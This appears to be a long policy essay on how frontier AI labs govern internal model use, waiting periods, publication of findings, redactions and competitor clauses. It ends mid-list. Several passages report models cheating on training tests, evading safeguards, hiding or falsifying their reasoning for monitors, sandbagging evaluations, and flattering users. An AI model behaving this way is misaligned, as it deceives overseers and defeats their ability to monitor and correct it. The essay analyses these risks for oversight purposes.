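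Outsiders learn about internal use late, if at all. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. That mattered less at the time because GPT-4 could do little research on its own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* contrasts AI with medicine, where drug companies have to give the US regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing, when people know least about the risks. The public usually first sees an AI model at its release, and by then the model may already have helped train its successor.

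A lab may also let its own staff use a model with fewer safeguards than the customer version would have. Stix and colleagues point out that researchers often experiment with versions that never refuse requests, even harmful ones. Safeguards tend to make a model less useful, so a lab in a hurry has a reason to loosen them for its staff.

### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The people who spoke to Mills in November 2026 worried mainly about control. They said recent models at both companies had become difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve this, but others doubted it and wanted the companies to stop training new models.

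Mills gives two technical reasons for the worry. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, labs try to catch bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to Mills' sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version for the monitors. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

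Some people involved want to keep the strongest models inside the companies and offer outsiders products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. That would prevent most public misuse and still provide some of the benefits. It would do much less to keep the models under control, because a model that can deceive its monitors could do more damage with access to a lab's training code than in a customer's chat window. Internal use would also leave a few people with sole access to the most capable AI. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing, and eventually threaten democratic institutions.

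Ending the training of new models would address both problems, but it would be a far larger sacrifice. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but slower releases would not in themselves limit how it uses a model internally. Anthropic's spokesperson did address internal use, saying that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to how it uses its own models.

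### Controls on internal use

A lab can test a model before its staff start using it widely, much as it would before a public release. Anthropic allowed 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal deployment, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* That is very little time to expose a model that hides its aims, though it may be enough to notice one that openly misbehaves.

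Stix and colleagues recommend testing for this kind of concealment, which they call scheming. A scheming model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. It could deliberately do badly in other tests, for example by pretending to know little about biological weapons, so a lab that misses the scheming can't trust its other results. Stix and colleagues also want outside experts to take part in the testing, with access to the model's written reasoning, the ability to train it further and enough time to do the work properly. In the most extreme case, the results could persuade a lab not to use the model at all.

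In November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, a rare public example of a lab restricting its own use of a model. The word "full" suggests that some staff were already using it. Even so, the delay directly affects research, unlike a delay in public release.

After testing, a lab can limit who uses the model and for what. Stix and colleagues suggest narrowing access as models become more capable. For example, security researchers might have full use of a model while sales staff have none. For risky actions, a lab could require approval from more than one person, as the US military does with nuclear weapons. It could also cap the amount of critical code that a model writes on its own. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* gives examples of uses that a lab might forbid, such as letting a model modify its own weights or put code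 into service without human approval.

Limits on internal use differ greatly in how much they slow research. Barring the sales department from using an unreleased model reduces the number of people who could misuse it but hardly delays the next model. Researchers are more likely to resist a ban on using it to work on training code, because that could delay the next model considerably.

Logs and automatic monitoring help a lab find out whether its staff and models follow the rules. A monitoring system might flag an unusual command or lock out a user who exceeds a limit. Outside testers have found gaps in labs' monitoring. Better monitoring would make internal use safer, but a model that obeys every rule can still speed up research.

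A lab might also want its safety researchers to use a model that it keeps from its other teams. It could approve specific projects, give them a fixed amount of computing power and log everything the researchers do. Deciding which projects qualify would be harder. For example, if researchers used the model to learn why it cheats on coding tests, the fix could make it safer but also better at programming, and so more useful for building AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* warns that a misaligned model could manipulate safety research, so the lab would need to protect this work rather than assume it is harmless because its purpose is good.

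### Telling people outside the lab

All these controls depend on the lab enforcing them on itself, and disclosure gives outsiders some chance to object. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose* proposes a report whenever a lab significantly changes how it uses internal models, and at least every 90 days. It gives priority to four subjects:

- the worrying behaviour that the lab watches for, and how it plans to respond;
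- the ways in which its internal models are more capable than its public ones;
- the safeguards on internal models;
- the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews, and how.

The last of these would be especially informative about automated research. If the share fell from 90 to 20 per cent in a year, outsiders would know that people were losing track of how the lab builds its models, even if nobody had reported an accident.

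Disclosure can add to acceleration risk. If a lab announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. The paper therefore suggests publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside assessors. California already requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. California's law does not specify what developers must reveal about the deployments themselves, and a regulator without access to the models would struggle to check the summaries.

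Anthropic's scaling policy also commits it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risk than those it has already analysed in public. Anthropic itself judges what counts as "significantly" greater, so a series of models like Model 2, each somewhat better than the last, might never trigger this duty, although the regular Risk Reports could still cover them. In those reports, Anthropic must also review any decision since the previous report to deploy such a high-risk model internally, explain how it made the decision and say whether it still seems reasonable. This review could embarrass the company into being more careful next time, but it comes too late to affect the original decision.

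### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November Amodei announced that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. Constantin also says Anthropic had by then declared that it met its own threshold for dramatically faster research, a stronger claim than it made in its stock market filing.

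Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes his proposal for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could increase substantially. It would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. In the same passage, Amodei explains that recursive self-improvement includes things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to write code for filtering data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. It also includes models building their own successors with no human involvement or understanding, which he thinks may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He proposes the waiting period to draw a line between the two without banning every use of AI in research.

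Anthropic's pledge still allows a lot of AI-assisted research. During the 14 days, its researchers can keep using older models to build the next one, and they can use the new model for safety work. The pledge covers only Anthropic's own research, so if the company released a model within the 14 days, engineers at rival labs could use it to improve their models before Anthropic's researchers could. Because the wait starts when training ends, it may not restrict the use of unfinished versions. Anthropic said its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of the model's development.

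The wait is also too short because it can end before the 30-day deadline for publishing a risk analysis. Even if Anthropic recognised on the last day of training that a model posed significantly greater risk, it could start using the model for capability research on day 15 and publish its analysis on day 30. With a 60-day wait, the public would have the analysis a month before that research began.

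### What a wait costs

Suppose a new model would let a lab do research 10 per cent faster than it can with its older models. With the new model, the lab could do the work it completes during a 14-day wait in 14 ÷ 1.1 = 12.7 days, so the wait delays its next model by only about 1.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay it by about eight days.

If the new model speeds up research by 50 per cent, a 14-day wait delays the lab's research by about five days and a 90-day wait delays it by 30. In general, a wait of *w* days delays it by *w* × *g* ÷ (1 + *g*) days, where *g* is the speedup (0.1 for 10 per cent).

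| Speedup from the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
| 50 per cent | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100 per cent | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The lab always loses less time than it waits, because it keeps working during the wait. The first row is probably the most realistic for now. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate, as METR's guesses imply, and four successive models contributed equally (the number of models is invented), each raised the pace by about 14 per cent. A 14-day wait would then set the lab back by less than two days per model.

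The actual loss could be smaller still, because researchers who know when they can start using a model can do other tasks first and save the work that needs it. But the loss would be larger if the new model could solve a problem that people and older models could not solve at all.

### When the wait is longer than the time between models

The formula works only if the wait ends before the lab finishes its next model. Suppose a lab needs 60 days to build each new model with its existing tools, and each model makes research 50 per cent faster than the one before. If the lab can use its first model immediately, it finishes the second in 40 days. With a 90-day wait, it gets no help from the first model and finishes the second on day 60. The wait delays the second model by 20 days, not the 30 the formula gives, because the last 30 days of the wait come after the second model is finished.

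The rest of the effect is on later models. On day 60 the lab starts work on a third model, still using its old tools. It can use the first model from day 90 and the second only from day 150. The following table continues the example.

| Model | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 14-day wait | Finished with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Day 40 | Day 45 | Day 60 |
| Third | Day 67 | Day 76 | Day 110 |
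| Fourth | Day 84 | Day 98 | Day 150 |
| Fifth | Day 96 | Day 115 | Day 177 |
| Sixth | Day 104 | Day 127 | Day 202 |

Without a wait, the time between models shrinks from 40 days to eight, and the lab has its sixth model after about three and a half months. With a 90-day wait, reaching the sixth model takes almost twice as long, because a new model can't speed up the lab's work until 90 days after it is finished. The lab can still finish other models in the meantime.

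The example exaggerates how fast this could happen, because pre-training alone takes weeks or months, however fast the researchers become. But the comparison explains why a wait could matter more later than it does today. A wait slows research little while models arrive months apart and each adds a modest speedup, but it would slow research much more if progress began to accelerate rapidly. Amodei said a wait would prevent self-improvement "from accelerating out of control", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the example, a 90-day wait slows the acceleration without ending it, since the time between models still falls from 60 days to about 26. An agency with the power to lengthen the wait could do so in response, provided it knew what was happening inside the labs.

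A legally required waiting period would also need a rule for small improvements. If it applied only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a lab could make many minor upgrades and use each one immediately. Ten upgrades that each sped up research by 5 per cent would make it about 63 per cent faster, and the lab might never have had to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that had completed a waiting period.

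### Is 14 days enough?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds Anthropic's offer so inadequate that it leaves him nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would pass between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would then give humanity an extra 84 days. He calls this assumption optimistic, since the number might be smaller.

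Even Häggström's figure of 84 days overstates the delay, because he assumes that research stops during each wait. In practice the lab would continue its research with older models. If each new generation sped up research by 50 per cent, six waits would delay it by about 28 days, and at 10 per cent by less than eight. If the wait is meant to postpone dangerous AI, his criticism is therefore stronger than his figures suggest.

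Amodei calls the 14-day wait a "first small step" and doesn't claim it is sufficient. The Straits Times reports his view that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting work on the next generation immediately. Anthropic would have 14 days to examine a model before using it for capability research, whereas it allowed one day for testing Mythos Preview before wide internal use. The extra time is a real benefit if the company uses it for testing and is willing to extend the wait when it finds a problem, regardless of how much the wait delays the next model.

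The two men disagree more deeply about what Anthropic should do while its competitors carry on. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever others do. Amodei believes that developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices, and says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He thinks that if Anthropic alone waited for a long time, it would lose part of its lead without making the other labs safer.

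But even with a lead of only a few months, that argument doesn't clearly explain why Anthropic chose 14 days and not 90. If each new model speeds up research by 10 per cent, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back about a week more per model than a 14-day wait, which it could probably tolerate. If each speeds it up by 50 per cent, the extra setback is about 25 days per model, and three or four models could use up the whole lead. Anthropic would then have a much stronger commercial reason for the short wait, but research would also be accelerating fast enough to make a long wait more urgent.

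## Deciding which findings to publish

A lab that keeps a model from its competitors can still help them by publishing how it built the model. The lab therefore has to decide whether to publish methods that make AI more capable, including safety methods that do so as a side effect. Its models may also discover things that people could misuse, such as a way to break encryption. Keeping these findings secret can prevent harm, but it also stops outsiders from checking the lab's claims.

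### Methods that make models more capable

In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic said it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It defined capability research as work that makes AI better at tasks in general, for example by making language models more efficient or improving reinforcement learning.

Google and OpenAI used to be much more open about their research. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT on it. According to the Washington Post, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff in February 2023 that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and was reluctant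 to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'.

OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training data, training method and computing power out of its technical report on the model, citing both competition and safety. A lab protecting its lead would withhold the same details as a lab trying to slow dangerous research, so outsiders can't infer the motive from the secrecy. The motive for hiding unflattering results is easier to infer, because hiding them does nothing to slow dangerous research.

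Keeping a method secret may delay rivals by only a few months. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining how it had trained it. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, with a paper describing the training, and OpenAI's secrecy then protected much less. DeepSeek may have started before it heard of o1. OpenAI had also given every competitor a useful hint by publishing graphs showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think.

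Anthropic's policy also has exceptions, as the word "generally" implies. In June 2025 its engineers published an account of how they built a research system in which one AI agent directs several others. The system did 90 per cent better than a single agent on an internal test. The account helps customers build products with Claude, but it is just as useful to a rival building a similar system.

A lab could estimate how much time each paper would save its rivals and weigh that against the benefit to everyone else. Academics need some knowledge of how frontier models work to study their safety, and governments need to know how much computing power labs use if they want to regulate it. If the estimate is uncertain, the lab can wait to publish, since it can't take a paper back afterward.

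### Safety methods that also raise capability

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began largely as safety research. It is often hard to write down exactly what an AI system should do, and a system that follows a badly written goal can do harm. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to avoid writing the goal down. People compare pairs of the system's attempts and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to score well with it. The researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

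OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Applying the method to the full-sized GPT-3 took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train the original. The resulting model followed instructions better and made up facts less often. It was also a far better product, and OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which set off the rush of late 2022.

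Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), argue that researchers should judge safety work by how much it improves safety relative to capability. Companies already have strong reasons to make models more capable, so safety improvements that come with capability will mostly happen without safety researchers. Hendrycks and Mazeika count helpfulness and following clear instructions as capabilities. By their standard, much of the improvement that human feedback made to GPT-3 was a gain in capability.

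Suppose dangerous AI is 36 months away and the safety work it requires will take 48 months, so that work will finish 12 months late. Researchers can publish one of two methods. Method A shortens the safety work by six months but brings dangerous AI four months closer. Method B shortens the safety work by three months and has no effect on capability.

| | Dangerous AI arrives after | Safety work takes | Safety is late by |
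|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 36 months | 48 months | 12 months |
| Method A | 32 months | 42 months | 10 months |
| Method B | 36 months | 45 months | 9 months |

Method A does twice as much for safety, but method B leaves the world better prepared, provided labs use it. A lab that ignores method B because it doesn't increase sales is still 12 months short. Every lab will use method A, because customers want it. If a single careless lab could cause a catastrophe, a modest improvement at every lab may be worth more than a larger one at the labs that were already careful.

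Ouyang and colleagues similarly argued that if aligning a model makes it worse at other tasks, developers have a reason to leave it unaligned, so they need alignment methods that reduce performance very little. This is a good argument for such methods, but it doesn't show that safety methods have to raise capability. Labs also adopt some measures that bring them no commercial benefit. OpenAI, for example, monitors its internal agents even though this takes extra compute.

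In 2023, Christiano defended the work on human feedback, arguing that it had only a modest effect on the pace of AI because developers would soon have found other ways to make language models useful. He also argued that delay would have led to more abrupt progress later. Ouyang and colleagues' results give him some support. Compared with the original GPT-3, people preferred a version that OpenAI had trained only to imitate good answers written by people, though they liked the version trained on comparisons better. Still, a somewhat worse chatbot might not have become so popular so quickly.

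The safety benefit is also debatable. Training on human feedback taught models to refuse many harmful requests, but it rewards answers that people like, which can make a model flatter its users, as GPT-4o did in April 2025.

The balance between safety and capability is difficult to measure. One attempt, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), combined many models' scores on capability tests into one number, then checked how closely scores on safety tests rose with it. Scores on several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness, largely rose with general capability, but scores for resistance to flattering users did not. A lab could run a similar check before publishing by training one model with its new method and one without. If the capability gain was large, the lab could publish only the parts that other labs need for safety, or share the method with them privately, though private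 sharing would still speed up those labs.

### Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI

Cryptography protects online payments, messages and software updates with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks that its researchers had discovered with Claude Mythos Preview. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes one that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without giving criminals anything to attack.

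The timing was also good, because the world is still replacing its older public-key cryptography with post-quantum methods, designed to withstand quantum computers, and people can reject a weak replacement before they depend on it. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green said that "this could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed more serious findings on 5 December. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Both companies now plan to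 move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027. They had previously expected this to take several years.

Anthropic and OpenAI promptly told the US government about the encryption flaws their models found and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), they have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. On 2 December, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. So few details are public that readers cannot reconcile the two statements.

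Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell the company that made it, wait for a repair and then publish. This works badly when the flaw is in the mathematics behind encryption, because nobody can repair it. Everyone who relies on it has to switch to something else, which can take years. Even after they switch, an attacker could decrypt messages recorded earlier. The labs therefore had good reason to warn people early and keep the attack method secret for much longer than the usual few months.

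Even the labs' vague warning revealed roughly where the weaknesses lie, because it recommended post-quantum methods as the remedy. Anyone with a strong enough model can now look there. Withholding a paper also achieves little if the lab then sells the model that could reproduce it. The labs said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, so their decision about publication depends partly on how well those safeguards work after release.

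### Should the labs stop looking?

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The labs' joint statement announced no pause. The request has a sensible basis, because each new attack is another secret that someone could steal or leak, and a small team has fewer people who could do either.

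Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. Such discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few labs, and cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. The joint statement cites Goldwasser and makes a similar case. It says that the labs test their models' cryptographic skills to learn what the models can do before release, and that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

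How much a pause would help depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discoveries. Two labs found weaknesses within months, which suggests that a third with an equally strong model could too. The two labs did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. Developers of open-weight models have recently been only months behind the best public models. Many organisations will need longer than that to replace their encryption, so they might be unprepared for an attack discovered elsewhere even if two American labs paused.

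A pause could also make releases more dangerous. If the labs stopped testing cryptographic skills but kept releasing stronger models, their customers might discover those skills first. Restricting the work to a small team would avoid this if the team still had time and computing power to test every new model before release.

Outsiders could verify some secret attacks without learning how they work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone could check the attack on HAWK, which ran in a few hours on a weaker version of the scheme, by running the code to see whether it recovered keys. If such an attack were unpublished, an outside body could create a new key and ask the lab to break it. Attacks that reduce the work needed but would still take far too long to carry out are harder to verify. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts must still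 read the theorem to confirm that it matches the lab's claim.

### The redactions in METR's report

METR's November report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research shows how secrecy can keep important evidence from readers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it had aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers when a finding depended on redacted evidence. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

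Mowshowitz notes that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks in Anthropic's research. This analysis matters because METR's finding that nothing obvious would stop the acceleration is one of the most worrying in the report. Redaction also makes it hard to settle the dispute over how much of the speedup came from AI, since METR based its estimate partly on evidence its critics can't see.

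METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Second opinions from more readers would therefore have been especially useful. The public would have lost little if the hidden evidence had been a single clear number that METR could confirm.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, he asked the company to supply the full report or justify each redaction. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White gave one general reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White conceded that the redactions make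 METR's work hard to verify, and called this "a trade-off".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

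Byrne's second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave. A document that a few politicians read in confidence speeds up rivals only if somebody leaks it. The risk of a leak grows with each reader, but Anthropic accepts a similar risk when it shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. The company could also reduce the risk by letting the committee read the report in a secure room without keeping a copy.

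### How a lab could justify a redaction

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is consistent with its 2023 policy and may well be right, though the redactions also protect its profits. To show that it is acting for safety, a lab could explain what kind of information each redaction removes and how that information would help a rival. Details of a training method could save a competitor months of work. Knowing the overall pace of a lab's progress would probably save the competitor much less work, though it might persuade the competitor to spend more.

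An outside expert with no stake in the lab could then read the hidden passages and estimate how much time they would save a rival. The expert could also consider whether the lab could publish a less precise version instead. For example, Anthropic might publish that a shortage of chips was unlikely to slow its research within a year, without revealing how many chips it had.

The lab could also set a date for publishing the withheld passages. If a rival is six months behind, a training method that would help it today will be of little use once it has caught up. A lab that only wants to avoid speeding up rivals should be willing to publish the method then. If it still refuses, it is probably protecting something else, unless the information could also help people steal or misuse its models.

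Anthropic's scaling policy requires some of this for the company's own Risk Reports. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as reasons for redaction, but says there may be others. It promises to disclose every redaction in the public version and aims to justify each one briefly. In a full outside review, the reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and then addresses four questions in public:

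- What kind of information has Anthropic removed, and how much?
- Does the reviewer agree with the reasons Anthropic gives?
- Do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
- Do any of them affect a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report?

These are good questions, but the policy doesn't apply them to METR's November report, which was METR's own work. Even for Risk Reports, the policy guarantees a full review only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has reportedly said it meets that threshold. Anthropic's scaling officer, chief executive, board or trust decides whether the redactions are heavy enough to require a full review.

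A lab can also leave evidence out of a report, so that there is no redaction to review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found this problem in Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet the report relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave these out. In November METR handled the problem better by listing in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If every Risk Report included a similar list, readers would know what evidence the lab had relied on, even where they could not see it.

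## Deciding what to do when competitors take less care

A lab that delays a model, restricts its use or keeps a method secret loses time and revenue, while its competitors can carry on. Some therefore argue that a careful lab should not stop alone. In its scaling policy, Anthropic reasons that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if a careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace.

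A lab can't stop its competitors by stopping itself, but its withdrawal makes the world more dangerous only if it increases the risk from other labs by more than the risk the lab itself posed. That could happen if customers, researchers and chips moved to a careless lab, or if the careful lab had been developing safety methods that everyone used. Withdrawal could also reduce the risk from the other labs, since having one fewer competitor gives them less reason to hurry.

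### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In its first scaling policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards fell short of what a model's abilities required. GovAI points out that even this version said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also make the case for regulation to the US government.

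Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in version 3.0, in February 2026. It gave several reasons besides competition. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and a single company might be unable to build the safeguards that later models would need. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. PC Gamer quotes him as telling Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

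According to GovAI, the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a very expensive pause. This is a good argument for changing the policy, and it would apply to some extent even if every competitor were careful.

Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules could lead to much the same safeguards. But labs usually know little about one another's unreleased models, and without evidence about competitors, Anthropic now keeps the weaker safeguards where it would previously have kept the strong ones.

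### What Anthropic still promises

Appendix A of the current policy, version 3.4, lists three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
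| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors | Yes, if necessary, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

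The commitment about a clear lead is the most demanding, but it applies only while the lead lasts. If Anthropic stopped with a four-month lead, it would have to wait about four months at most. The commitment also depends on clear evidence about models that competitors keep secret. Anthropic has reportedly said that it meets the threshold for automated research. But OpenAI already rates one of its own models as High for self-improvement, so Anthropic could hardly be sure that no competitor will soon meet the threshold too.

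A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment about strong safety measures, even if all the others are careful. None of the three commitments would then require a delay in the case that worried Anthropic, where a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It may still pause without a firm commitment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new models in November.

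The policy adds some checks for decisions based on marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because other developers' models pose that risk anyway. In its Risk Report, Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors', say how the comparison affected its decision, describe any benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

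These checks are useful because any company could use the argument they limit to justify almost anything. However, the policy doesn't say who judges whether marginal risk played a "major" role, so an executive who wanted to avoid the extra approval could say the decision rested mainly on the model's benefits. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers. Readers could therefore learn from a Risk Report that Anthropic considered a model dangerous and was going ahead with it.

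### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It says it would first:

- check carefully that the other developer's release has really changed the risks;
- tell the public about the change;
- satisfy itself that severe harm would not become meaningfully more likely overall;
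- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it. The last condition allows a large drop in protection. If OpenAI's filters stopped 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a careless competitor's stopped 20 per cent, OpenAI could let its own fall to 30 per cent and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would rule this out, and OpenAI would assess that risk itself. Still, OpenAI's normal requirements apply until it announces a change, whereas Anthropic has already turned many of its old requirements into recommendations for the industry.

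Google DeepMind had added a broader statement to its *Frontier Safety Framework* two months earlier. The company said that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, because some protections do little for society unless all the relevant developers have them. This argument is reasonable for theft, because a thief will take the less protected of two equally capable models. It is less convincing for a model that might sabotage the lab that built it, because monitoring that model is useful whatever other labs do.

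Within about six months, all three labs had written into their frameworks that their precautions could depend on their competitors' precautions. They may have copied one another, or each may have noticed the same problem as competition increased.

### Four labs with a 2 per cent risk each

Suppose four labs each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. If one lab withdraws and nothing else changes, this total risk falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. For the withdrawal to increase the total risk, the risk from each of the other three labs would have to rise by about a third, to more than about 2.7 per cent.

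The result depends on how careful the lab that withdraws was, and on how many of the others react.

| Case | Total risk before | Total risk after, if nobody reacts | Withdrawal backfires if |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four labs have a 2 per cent risk | 7.8 per cent | 5.9 per cent | The other three each rise above 2.7 per cent |
| The same, but only one lab reacts | 7.8 per cent | 5.9 per cent | That lab rises above 4 per cent |
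| The lab that withdraws had a risk of only 0.5 per cent | 6.4 per cent | 5.9 per cent | The other three each rise above 2.2 per cent |

A very careful lab removes little risk by withdrawing, so even a small increase in risk from other labs' reactions outweighs the reduction. This supports Anthropic's argument if Anthropic is much safer than its competitors. But a lab that overestimates how careful it is will also overestimate the case for continuing.

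The labs' risks may also not be independent. If all the labs use similar training methods, the same hidden flaw could make any of their models dangerous. In the extreme case, either all four labs cause a catastrophe or none does, so the total risk is 2 per cent whether there are four labs or three. One lab's withdrawal would then not reduce the total risk, and would raise it if it increased the other labs' risk.

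Anthropic's argument is even stronger if the first lab to build extremely powerful AI determines what happens to everyone, because then only that lab's risk matters. Suppose a careful lab has a 1 per cent risk, three others have 3 per cent each, and all four are equally likely to be first. The total risk is the average, 2.5 per cent. If the careful lab withdraws, the total risk rises to 3 per cent, even though the others are as careful as before. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether every lab with powerful AI adds a separate risk or only the first lab's risk matters.

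Nobody could directly observe a lab's risk rising from 2 to 2.7 per cent. Researchers would have to look for changes in the things that affect it. After one lab paused, they could check whether its competitors:

- spent less time testing models before using or releasing them;
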